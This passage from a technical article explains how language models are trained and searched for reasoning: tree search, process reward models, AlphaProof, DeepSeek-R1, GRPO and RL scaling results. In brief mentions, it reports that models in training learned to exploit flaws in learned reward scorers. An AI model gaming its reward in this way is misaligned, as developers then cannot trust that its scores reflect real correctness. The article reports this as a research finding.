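| 50% | 0% | 97.4% | 59.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 97.5% | 60.3% |

More tries help little when the checker accepts mistakes. If it accepts one wrong step in five and never rejects a correct one, even unlimited tries raise the chance of success only from 81.0% to 81.1%. Real checkers may well do worse, because their errors are not independent. A checker that misses one kind of mistake is likely to miss it every time, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring step will tend to select steps the checker scores too highly.

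Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors can build up even when each error looks harmless. In one example, a program writes a string of 0s and 1s and gets a higher reward for each 1. Its value estimates are correct but one step behind, so they reflect every choice except the latest. Both options for the next digit then get the same score, so using these estimates to choose digits works no better than choosing at random.

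The late estimate still shows whether the previous digit was good, which is useful to a program that can go back. Their algorithm, VGB, therefore moves through the tree of partial answers by randomly adding or erasing a step, with probabilities that depend on the value estimates. They prove that for a broad class of errors, VGB's accuracy does not decline as answers get longer. In tests on matching brackets and writing test cases for Python programs, VGB outperformed simpler ways of using the same estimates.

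### Searching while answering

The simplest way to use several reasoning paths is to sample complete answers independently. Majority voting then picks the most common answer, while best-of-N picks the one that a scorer rates highest. Both methods compare only complete answers, so they continue each path to the end even if its first step is wrong.

*Tree of Thoughts*, by Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), searches over partial answers instead. Applying the method requires deciding what counts as a step, how the model proposes steps, how to evaluate the resulting states, and in what order to explore them. The team's best-known test used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can make 24 through 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

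The program asked GPT-4 to propose possible first equations. For each one, it asked GPT-4 three times whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, with "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" as the options. It kept the five best states and repeated the procedure for the second and third equations. On 100 fairly hard games, this method solved 74%, compared with 4% for ordinary chains of thought and 9% for majority voting over 100 chains. About 60% of the ordinary chains made the game unwinnable with their first equation.

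The search involved no training, so it drew on abilities GPT-4 already had. At least one of 100 sampled chains was correct in 49% of the games, so the search solved at least 25 games that all 100 chains missed. Repeated sampling can therefore understate what a model can solve. But the Game of 24 suits the search unusually well, because it takes only three steps and simple arithmetic reveals many dead ends.

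Monte Carlo tree search decides more carefully where to spend effort. Each round begins at the problem and follows the most promising steps through the tree until it reaches a state that the search has not yet expanded. The model proposes next steps from there, a value model estimates the chance of success, and the program uses that estimate to update every step along the path. At each state it follows the step a with the highest score:

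score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × π(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after taking step a, π(a | s) is the probability the model gives that step, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total number of tries from that state. The constant c sets how much the search favours steps it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried one step 14 times, with an average value of 0.5 and a model probability of 0.7, and another step twice, with an average value of 0.4 and a model probability of 0.3. Their scores are about 0.69 and 0.80, so the search tries the second step next, despite its lower average value, because it has been tried less often.

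More search doesn't always give better answers. Mahila and Maurya (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, ran two tree-search methods on small Llama models with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per problem. One method, which merges similar branches to save effort, found candidate solutions quickly but often discarded every unexplored path, after which a larger budget made no difference. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) tries to make accuracy rise with the budget by changing how an AlphaZero-style search divides its effort among candidate steps.

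Much of the branching may also be unnecessary. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) added a quick test of whether a step needs alternatives and let the model continue without branching if it didn't. On GSM8K and MATH500, this cut tokens, model calls and running time by 75–85%, often with little or no loss of accuracy. Both benchmarks are fairly easy by current standards, and harder problems may have more steps where alternatives are worth exploring.

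### Learned scores for steps

A search needs a way to evaluate its states. In the Game of 24, the model can evaluate them itself, but for most problems researchers train a separate scorer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two usual kinds. An outcome reward model takes a problem and a complete solution and predicts the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model takes the problem and the steps so far and predicts the probability that the latest step is correct.

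The main early evidence for process reward models is *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI. They fine-tuned the GPT-4 base model to write solutions with one step per line. People then labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The team mostly gave the labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, to get the most from their labelling. The dataset contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

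A solution's score was the product of its step probabilities. The team sampled up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and the highest-scoring one was correct for 78.2% of the problems. They also tested the scorers on recent exam questions that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, choosing among 100 solutions to each.

| Exam | Number of questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
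|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The two scorers in the table were trained on different solutions, so the comparison is imperfect. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for each scorer and varied only the type of label, with the large process reward model replacing the human labellers. Scorers trained on step labels still did clearly better. The researchers think this is because a wrong final answer doesn't show where a solution failed, and nearly every solution to a hard problem fails somewhere. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found little difference between the label types on grade-school problems, which Lightman's team attributes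 to that study's smaller number of step labels.

Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use RL to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result shows that step scores are good for choosing among finished solutions, but the scores could still make poor rewards because a model in training can learn to exploit a scorer's mistakes.

Human labels are also expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced them with an automatic estimate. A model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the label depends on how many of the final answers are correct. If two of eight continuations succeed, the estimated value of the state is 0.25. A scorer trained on these labels was better at choosing among open Llama models' solutions to MATH problems than one trained on OpenAI's human labels. *Math-Shepherd* attributes this partly to having four times as much data and partly to the human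 labels describing solutions by GPT-4. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) obtained step scores without any step labels, using about 38 times less computation than *Math-Shepherd*'s method.

Such labels measure a step's chance of leading to success, not whether the step is correct. A correct first step in solving a very hard problem gets a low label because most continuations fail, while a false step can get a high label if the model usually recovers from it.

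Step scorers also tend to work less well on unfamiliar problems. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that the scorers' ratings tracked correctness more closely on GSM8K and MATH, the source of their training problems, than on other tests. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites similar findings for harder mathematics, where language models prompted to criticise each step did better than existing process reward models.

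A scorer that ranks complete answers well may still guide a search poorly, because one wrong score can remove the only correct path. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) studied models that refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On MATH500, ranking finished answers with an outcome reward model beat search guided by step scores by 9.85 percentage points. The paper suggests that the step scores may be weak and that keeping only the top candidate at each stage may waste the information they do contain. The advantage disappeared when the outcome reward model was trained only on easier problems from GSM8K.

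### Training on the paths that search finds

Search improves answers without changing the model. To make the improvement last, a developer can train the model on the successful paths. The Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this without searching a tree of paths. The model writes a chain of thought for each problem, and the developer keeps the chains that end in the right answer and trains the model on them before the next round. When the model gets a problem wrong, the developer gives it the correct answer and asks for a chain of thought that leads to that answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes STaR as an approximation of the policy gradient.

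Expert iteration is the more general method. A slower procedure, usually a search, acts as the expert and finds better answers than the model gives on its own. The model learns to imitate those answers, and the expert uses the improved model in the next round. AlphaZero's training loop is the best-known example. Large language model developers also use it, and Lambert lists it alongside RL in the training of GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2025.

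A good search could give a model abilities that ordinary RL would be unlikely to reach. For example, the model solves the 20-step problem once in a million attempts, too rarely for RL on final answers to make progress. A search with a reliable step checker could find the solution quickly, and training on that solution would immediately make the model more likely to produce it. With an unreliable checker, the search would often miss the solution. It could also return flawed paths that happen to end in the right answer, and the model would then learn to imitate them.

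rStar-Math, a system that Microsoft researchers published in January 2025, combined tree search, step scores and training. It ran Monte Carlo tree search over solutions in which each step came with Python code, and it discarded steps whose code failed to run. The results trained both a small language model and a scorer that learned to rank better steps above worse ones. After four rounds of this, models with a few billion parameters had improved greatly at competition mathematics, though the system also searched when it answered test problems, so its scores do not reflect training alone.

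*DeepSearch* (2025) moved tree search into the RL stage. It avoids defining a reasoning step by treating every 256 tokens as one, which allows about 64 steps in an answer of 16,384 tokens. With longer steps, the tree had too few branches to find correct solutions reliably.

### AlphaProof and the proof checker

The AlphaZero approach has worked best in formal mathematics, where a program checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. A state consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. An action is a tactic, a short command meant to advance the proof, which Lean either carries out or rejects.

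Lean checks whether a tactic is legal and whether a proof is complete, but not whether a legal tactic brings the proof closer to completion. AlphaProof therefore still needs a value estimate. Each tactic receives a reward of −1, so the network learns to predict how many tactics remain. If a proof splits into several parts, the value is that of the longest part, which encourages the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

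AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It first trained on code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs written by people. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements to supply enough starting points for RL. The system searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, trained on those it found and discarded its failed attempts. Mistranslations did little harm because the system could still try to prove or disprove the altered statements.

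RL did much more than refine the network's existing behaviour. After RL, AlphaProof solved about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search. Versions from earlier in training did not reach that level even with far more search. This is stronger evidence of new ability than a higher score on the first attempt, because the earlier versions had many more chances to find the proofs. However, a finite search cannot show that the earlier versions could never have found them.

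More computation per problem raised the scores further. The table gives results on past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Computation per problem | Method | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | Tree search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | Tree search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | RL on the problem, then search | 53.9% | 45.5% |
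| 500 TPU days | RL on the problem, then search | 58.3% | 56.1% |

For the results in the bottom two rows, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variations on the target problem, and AlphaProof trained on these before trying the problem again. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof used this method to solve three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It took two to three days on each. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

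Wrongly accepted steps limit search in ordinary language. Lean removes this problem, but most reasoning has no equivalent of Lean. *LeanPRM* (2026) carries over some of Lean's reliability by using Lean to label proof steps and then training a scorer that reads only ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step scorers in general bring back the opacity and openness to exploitation that developers had avoided by checking final answers with a program. It proposes checking each step with a program instead, which requires steps whose inputs and outputs have a defined type.

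### DeepSeek's failed attempts and the replies

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two methods that DeepSeek tried early in the project and abandoned. One was the use of process reward models, with which the team found three problems. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define. It was also hard to tell whether a given step was correct, because automatic labels could be poor and human labels were too expensive to collect in large numbers. Finally, the model being trained learned to exploit the reward model, so the team would have had to keep retraining the reward model. The team found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but in large-scale RL the benefit did not justify the extra computation.

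DeepSeek's second attempt followed AlphaZero. The model divided its answers into marked steps, a value model guided a Monte Carlo tree search for correct answers, and the team then trained both models on the results. Because there were far more possible continuations than in chess, the team limited how many the search could consider, but the search then tended to settle on poor solutions. The value model was also hard to train well enough to guide each step, so the system did not keep improving over repeated rounds as AlphaGo had. DeepSeek concluded that tree search can help when a model is answering, but that using it to improve the model repeatedly remained very difficult.

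DeepSeek gives another reason in its comparison of RL algorithms. A model with a long chain of thought often revises what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer is a poor predictor of the final result. In the prime-number problem, a list that lacks 19 leads to a wrong answer if the model always goes straight on to the sum. If the model usually goes back and checks its list, the incomplete list may be nearly as likely to lead to the right answer as a correct one. Early mistakes therefore become less useful for predicting whether a model will succeed as it gets better at correcting itself.

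DeepSeek warned against taking these results as proof that tree search and process rewards don't work for language models, but people have often cited them that way. DeepSeek reported no scores for either attempt, so outsiders cannot tell how close they came to working. rStar-Math, which appeared in the same month, got a repeated cycle of search and training to work, but with much smaller models, shorter solutions and code to check the steps.

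*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) addressed the difficulty with long chains of thought more directly. Its value model, with 1.5 billion parameters, estimates the chance of success at every token, so nobody has to define what counts as a step. The search compares blocks of text and continues from those with the best estimates. On four mathematics competitions, this did better than majority voting, best-of-N and search with existing process reward models. A value model for long reasoning is therefore feasible, despite the problem of later revisions. However, the improvement came from searching while answering, which DeepSeek had already accepted could work. DeepSeek's doubts about using search to train a large general model are harder to answer, and AlphaProof overcame them only where Lean could check the steps.

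### Searching inside one chain of thought

A model can also learn to search within its own text. In the prime-number problem, it might write the sum 58, check the list, find that 19 is missing and correct the answer to 77. It tries a path, tests it and goes back within one chain of thought, without an outside program to store a tree or choose the next branch. DeepSeek used this approach for R1, whose RL rewarded final answers and let the model reach them through any sequence of attempts and corrections.

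Searching within a single chain of thought avoids having to define steps or score them separately. The model can also use what it learned from a failed attempt, which it cannot do when it samples answers independently. But the chain keeps growing, and each new token takes more computation because the model has to process all the earlier ones. The model may also lose track of what it has already tried, or pursue a wrong idea to the end.

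*DeepSeek-R1* argues that a long chain of reasoning uses tokens much more effectively than majority voting. On a set of 2024 competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.7% with answers averaging 711 tokens, while R1 solved 61.8% with 8,793 tokens. Voting over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 and barely raised GPT-4o's score. But the two models were trained differently, so this is not a controlled comparison of the methods. Voting over 64 chains also raised R1's own score on the 2024 AIME from 79.8% to 86.7%, so searching within a chain evidently does not make other kinds of search redundant.

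Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained pairs of very small models from scratch on two games. One model in each pair learned from complete records of a search, including its dead ends, and wrote out a similar search when solving a new problem. The other learned only from correct solutions and made several independent attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. They compared the models at equal total computation.

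The backtracking model did worse than the other model at Countdown, in which a player combines four numbers to reach a target, but better at hard Sudoku puzzles. In Countdown, it had copied the inefficient search in its training data, while the other model found more direct routes. Writing out every step also seems to have stopped the backtracking model from doing easy parts of the work internally. When the team removed one intermediate step from the training records, the backtracking model performed about as well as the other model.

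RL improved the backtracking models at every level of computation, and they found effective search strategies that were not in their training data. The models trained only on correct solutions became more accurate on the first attempt but gained less from additional attempts. RL therefore helped most when a model could already explore and recover from mistakes.

The experiment was limited to small models, with 17 and 38 million parameters. In both games, a program could recognise a correct answer instantly, which favours making many attempts. Qin and colleagues also compared backtracking only with independent sampling, not with an explicit tree search guided by a step scorer. Their results give no reason to think that one long chain is always the best use of computation, but they help explain why RL on final answers could succeed without an external search.

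## Rewarding correct answers to long chains of thought

In the method that overtook explicit search, the model writes several complete chains of thought for a problem, a program checks only the final answers, and training makes the chains that ended correctly more likely. This requires no search tree and no scorer for individual steps. DeepSeek settled on this approach after its tree search failed.

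The reward doesn't score individual steps, but over many attempts it can still favour useful habits. Suppose a model rechecks its list of primes in half of its attempts, and gets the sum right 60% of the time when it does and 20% when it doesn't. Then 75% of its correct chains include the check, compared with 33% of its wrong ones. Reinforcing the correct chains therefore makes checking more common.

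### Learning from a group of answers

The best-known algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with DeepSeekMath. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. Its advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the answer up or down, is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

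GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and uses their mean reward as the baseline. PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward from the answer so far. GRPO doesn't need this network, so it avoids the difficulty of judging unfinished chains of thought.

In a group of eight answers, two of which are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The values for other groups of eight are as follows.

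| Right answers | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

Training strongly reinforces a correct answer that is rare in its group. But when all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem one time in four, about 90% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. That share falls to 8% for a problem it solves one time in a hundred, and to one group in 125,000 for a problem it solves one time in a million. Problems the model almost never solves therefore contribute almost nothing to its training, even if the developer includes many of them.

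In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that leaving such groups out of each batch raised the level at which performance flattened. Permanently dropping problems once the model had solved them at least 90% of the time also raised it.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. Developers often make several updates from the same batch, so the model being trained drifts away from the one that wrote the answers. Let ρ be a token's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For each token, GRPO maximises

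min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token in a right answer earns nothing further once it has become 20% more likely, and a token in a wrong answer stops falling under this rule once it has become 20% less likely.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The first prominent result came from OpenAI's o1, which solved 74.4% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). GPT-4o, the company's existing general model, solved 9.3% according to the table of results in that report, or 12% according to its text. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, o1 improved on GPT-4o far more in physics (from 59.5% to 92.8%) than in biology (from 61.6% to 69.2%). People comparing anonymous answers strongly preferred an early version of o1 for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but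 not for some language tasks. Training mainly for approval would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

The comparison with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of RL, because the two models may differ in other ways. OpenAI's plots are more informative. They show that o1's AIME accuracy rose smoothly as more computation was used for RL, and also as the model used more to think before answering. Choosing among finished answers raised the score further, to 83.3% with majority voting over 64 answers and to 93% when a learned scorer picked from 1,000. But OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, so outsiders could not tell whether rewards for final answers were enough to produce such a model.

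Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base. They describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of DeepSeek's report published in *Nature*. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model explored. They prompted the model to reason before answering, but didn't specify how to reason.

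During training, first-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. Majority voting brought it to 86.7%. RL was the only training between the 15.6% and 77.9% scores, so it must have caused that rise, which makes this much better evidence than a comparison of two products. Doubts remain about how much we can learn about reasoning from a benchmark gain.

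The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. During training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. While solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, an intermediate version squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, then stopped to write that it was having an "aha moment" and went back to the original equation. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was developing its own strategies. The phrase proves little, since a model can write it without having found anything. The rise in accuracy is stronger evidence that at least some of the new habits were useful.

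R1-Zero was also awkward to use. It mixed languages, followed instructions poorly and solved only 12.2% of the tasks in Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages. It first trained the model to imitate a few thousand readable chains of thought, then applied RL with rule-based rewards. In the third stage, the model learned to imitate more examples, about 800,000 according to Wang and colleagues, some of them unrelated to reasoning. Finally, DeepSeek applied RL to all kinds of prompts and added preference rewards. Wang and colleagues say DeepSeek chose this order because early reasoning skills are fragile, and it wanted to establish them before exposing the model to a learned reward. The table shows the scores of R1-Zero and of R1 after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming and IF-Eval tests instruction-following.

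| Test | R1-Zero | 1. Imitation | 2. RL, rule-based rewards | 3. More imitation | 4. RL, mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
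| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The first RL stage, which used rule-based rewards, raised the AIME score by 15 points and the AlpacaEval score for conversation by about 6. The last stage, which used mixed rewards, added less than 2 points on AIME and more than 25 on AlpacaEval. Part of this difference comes from the order of the stages, since little easy improvement in mathematics was left by the last one. Someone who saw only that stage could easily conclude that RL improves alignment but not reasoning.

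The finished R1 still scored somewhat lower than R1-Zero on CNMO (mathematics) and GPQA (science), and Guo and colleagues mark both differences as statistically significant. R1 was much better at programming, however.

### The same method at a trillion parameters

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) applied this approach to a trillion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Ant Group. The work is valuable more for the measurements taken during training than for its scale, since the model is only about one and a half times the size of DeepSeek-R1. The team sampled 16 answers per problem, rewarded correct answers and proper layout, and gradually raised the length limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

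The team trained a model with 104 billion parameters in the same way. It solved 89.1% of the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while the smaller model solved 71.7% after 5,200. The larger model also began to number its steps and verify its results without prompting, whereas the smaller one did this only when the team added a reward for it. The same reward therefore produced much better results with a stronger base model, as one would expect if RL can only reinforce what the model already sometimes writes.

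The model's tone also came from pretraining. It wrote of a "brain fart" when it found a mistake and wrote self-praise when a step worked. Tang and colleagues trace this language to internet forums in the pretraining data. In one printed chain, the model failed to make sense of the question and wrote that it would "wing it" with the answer 2.

After the first round of RL, the team collected the model's shortest correct chains, removed redundant passages and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. It then ran two more rounds of RL, the last of which taught the model to work within different length limits. The table gives first-attempt scores on three sets of competition problems.

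| Stage | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RL | 84.2% | 66.2% | 59.3% |
| Fine-tuning on its own shortened chains | 88.1% | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Second RL | 92.5% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| Third RL, short answers (2,353 tokens on average) | 68.8% | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| Third RL, long answers (20,817 tokens on average) | 91.4% | 78.4% | 72.7% |

Some of the improvement after the first stage came from fine-tuning on the shortened chains rather than from RL, with the fine-tuning adding about four or five points on each test. In the later stages, correct answers could take several forms, so the team replaced its rule-based check with a language model that compared each answer with a reference answer.

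*Ring-Zero* also complicates the claim that RL makes models think longer because harder problems need it. In the first round, the team summed the training signal over all tokens, which gives long answers more weight. Answers then grew even on simple questions the model already got right every time. In tests on the smaller model, averaging the signal within each answer kept the length flat, and doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled answer length but barely improved the reward. Longer chains help on hard problems, as the table shows, but growth in length during training is not by itself evidence of better reasoning.

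The team's most relevant measurement for the wider dispute is pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 answers to a problem is correct. It rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, kept rising. Tang and colleagues concluded that RL has a discovery phase, when the model starts to solve problems it had practically never solved before, and a sharpening phase, when it becomes more reliable at problems it can already solve.

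If this is right, both sides of the dispute have described part of the same process. But a test score also levels off when few unsolved problems remain, or when the model can learn nothing more from the training problems, so the end of discovery in this run may not reflect a general limit of RL. Tang and colleagues describe the newly discovered solutions as dormant abilities from pretraining. They also think RL cannot supply a mathematical concept that is absent from the pretraining data, but their experiment did not test this.

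### How far more training goes

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took about 100,000 GPU-hours, which according to Khatri and colleagues was 3.75% of the computation for its pretraining. Developers have since spent far more on RL, with an increase of over tenfold between o1 and its successor o3 alone. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out what such increases buy. They described accuracy R after an amount of computation C with an S-shaped curve:

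R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the accuracy at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation needed for half of the eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours and B = 1. It reaches 40% after 4,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 12,000 and 56% after 36,000, so each tripling of computation adds less than the one before.

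The team's longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the model's accuracy in the second half, measured as its average success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems that the team had held back from the training set.

Many popular adjustments to the algorithm changed how fast a model approached its ceiling but had little effect on the ceiling itself. However, computing the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% in one early version of the method. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and it passed the small model's performance with a sixth of the RL computation. The ceiling therefore depends on the model, dataset and training method, and is not a limit of RL in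 general. Because it is an average, it also can't show whether RL made the model solve new problems or only made it more reliable on familiar ones. Khatri and colleagues left how to split computation between pretraining and RL to later work.

The S-shape is partly an assumption, since the formula always includes a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler curve on which every doubling of computation brings the same gain. The two fitted almost equally well over the first 200 training steps. When training continued to 350 steps, a model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler curve, while one trained on mathematics and programming flattened as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were fairly reliable for mathematics and less so for programming and planning.

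Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows that when Meta trained a commercial model with RL, pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Accuracy also rose on tasks the model had not trained on. This growth must eventually level off because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but Meta had evidently not reached that point.

### From mathematics to other tasks

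RL on mathematics trains reasoning broadly only if the gains extend to other subjects. The experiment by Yin and colleagues gave one sign that they do, since training on mathematics prompts greatly improved a small model's programming. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest comparison with imitation. It tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that many were good at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere or had even become worse. Models trained with RL carried their gains over to other subjects more consistently than models trained by imitation.

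Those models differed in many other respects, so the team ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy to imitate a larger Qwen model's correct solutions to a set of mathematics problems. They trained another on the same problems with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. The table gives the average score on four mathematics tests and the scores on the other tests. ACPBench covers planning, and HeadQA covers medical questions. The last four tests need little reasoning and cover conversation, common sense about time, instruction-following and the detection of false statements.

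| Test | Base model | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| GPQA | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| IFEval | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

RL on mathematics improved every score, whereas imitation lowered six of the eight scores outside mathematics. Some of these changes are too large to be changes in knowledge or reasoning. Neither copy of the model was trained on planning, yet both gained more than 50 points on the planning test ACPBench, probably largely because they learned to give answers in a form the test could score. HaluEval usually requires a yes or no, so the imitating model's accuracy of 2.3% suggests that it often gave neither.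 The experiment clearly shows that RL disturbed the model less than imitation did, but only partly shows that reasoning learned from mathematics carried over to other tasks.

Measurements of the models' outputs support this reading. The RL model's token probabilities stayed much closer to the base model's than the imitation-trained model's did. On mathematics, RL mostly raised the probabilities of logical connectives such as "but" and "so", while imitation shifted those of many kinds of words, including some irrelevant to the task. Huan and colleagues think that RL preserves general abilities because the model learns from its own text. This fits the earlier finding that safety training harms reasoning less when the model writes the examples itself.

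Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison in October 2026 with the same collection of mathematics problems and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. RL improved mathematics in both models. On many other tasks, however, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions, and RL sometimes caused forgetting. Imitation made Gemma worse on everything outside mathematics, but the Qwen model trained by imitation did better than the RL models on GPQA. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not, so the difference between them may reflect the stage at which RL began as much as the model family.

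Cheng and colleagues explain these results by treating reasoning as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In their simplified mathematical model, training on a problem x changes the probability of choosing strategy z on another problem x′ as follows:

new π(z | x′) ∝ old π(z | x′) × [ new π(z | x) / old π(z | x) ]^c

The exponent c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. If the model uses algebra half the time and lists cases half the time on both problems, and training raises the share of algebra on x to 90%, then with c = 0.5 the share on x′ rises to 75%. This helps if algebra solves x′. If only listing cases works, the chance of success from the choice of strategy drops from 50% to 25%, and the model appears to have forgotten how to list cases, although it could still do so when it selects that method.

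In this theoretical model, imitation reinforces only the strategies the teacher used, while RL reinforces every strategy that leads to a right answer, in proportion to how much the base model already favoured it. RL would therefore be less prone to forgetting, though it could still happen. The theory assumes that training problems do not interfere with one another, which is unlikely to be true of real data, but it explains the conflicting results better than the general claim that RL carries over and imitation does not.

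### Reinforcement learning in the models of late 2026

Leading developers now describe RL as a standard part of how their models learn to reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through RL, and that training teaches them to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize mistakes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for an older Google model, mentions RL that can use data for multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Meta rewards Muse Spark for correct answers and penalizes it for long thinking. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later reached higher scores by lengthening its answers again.

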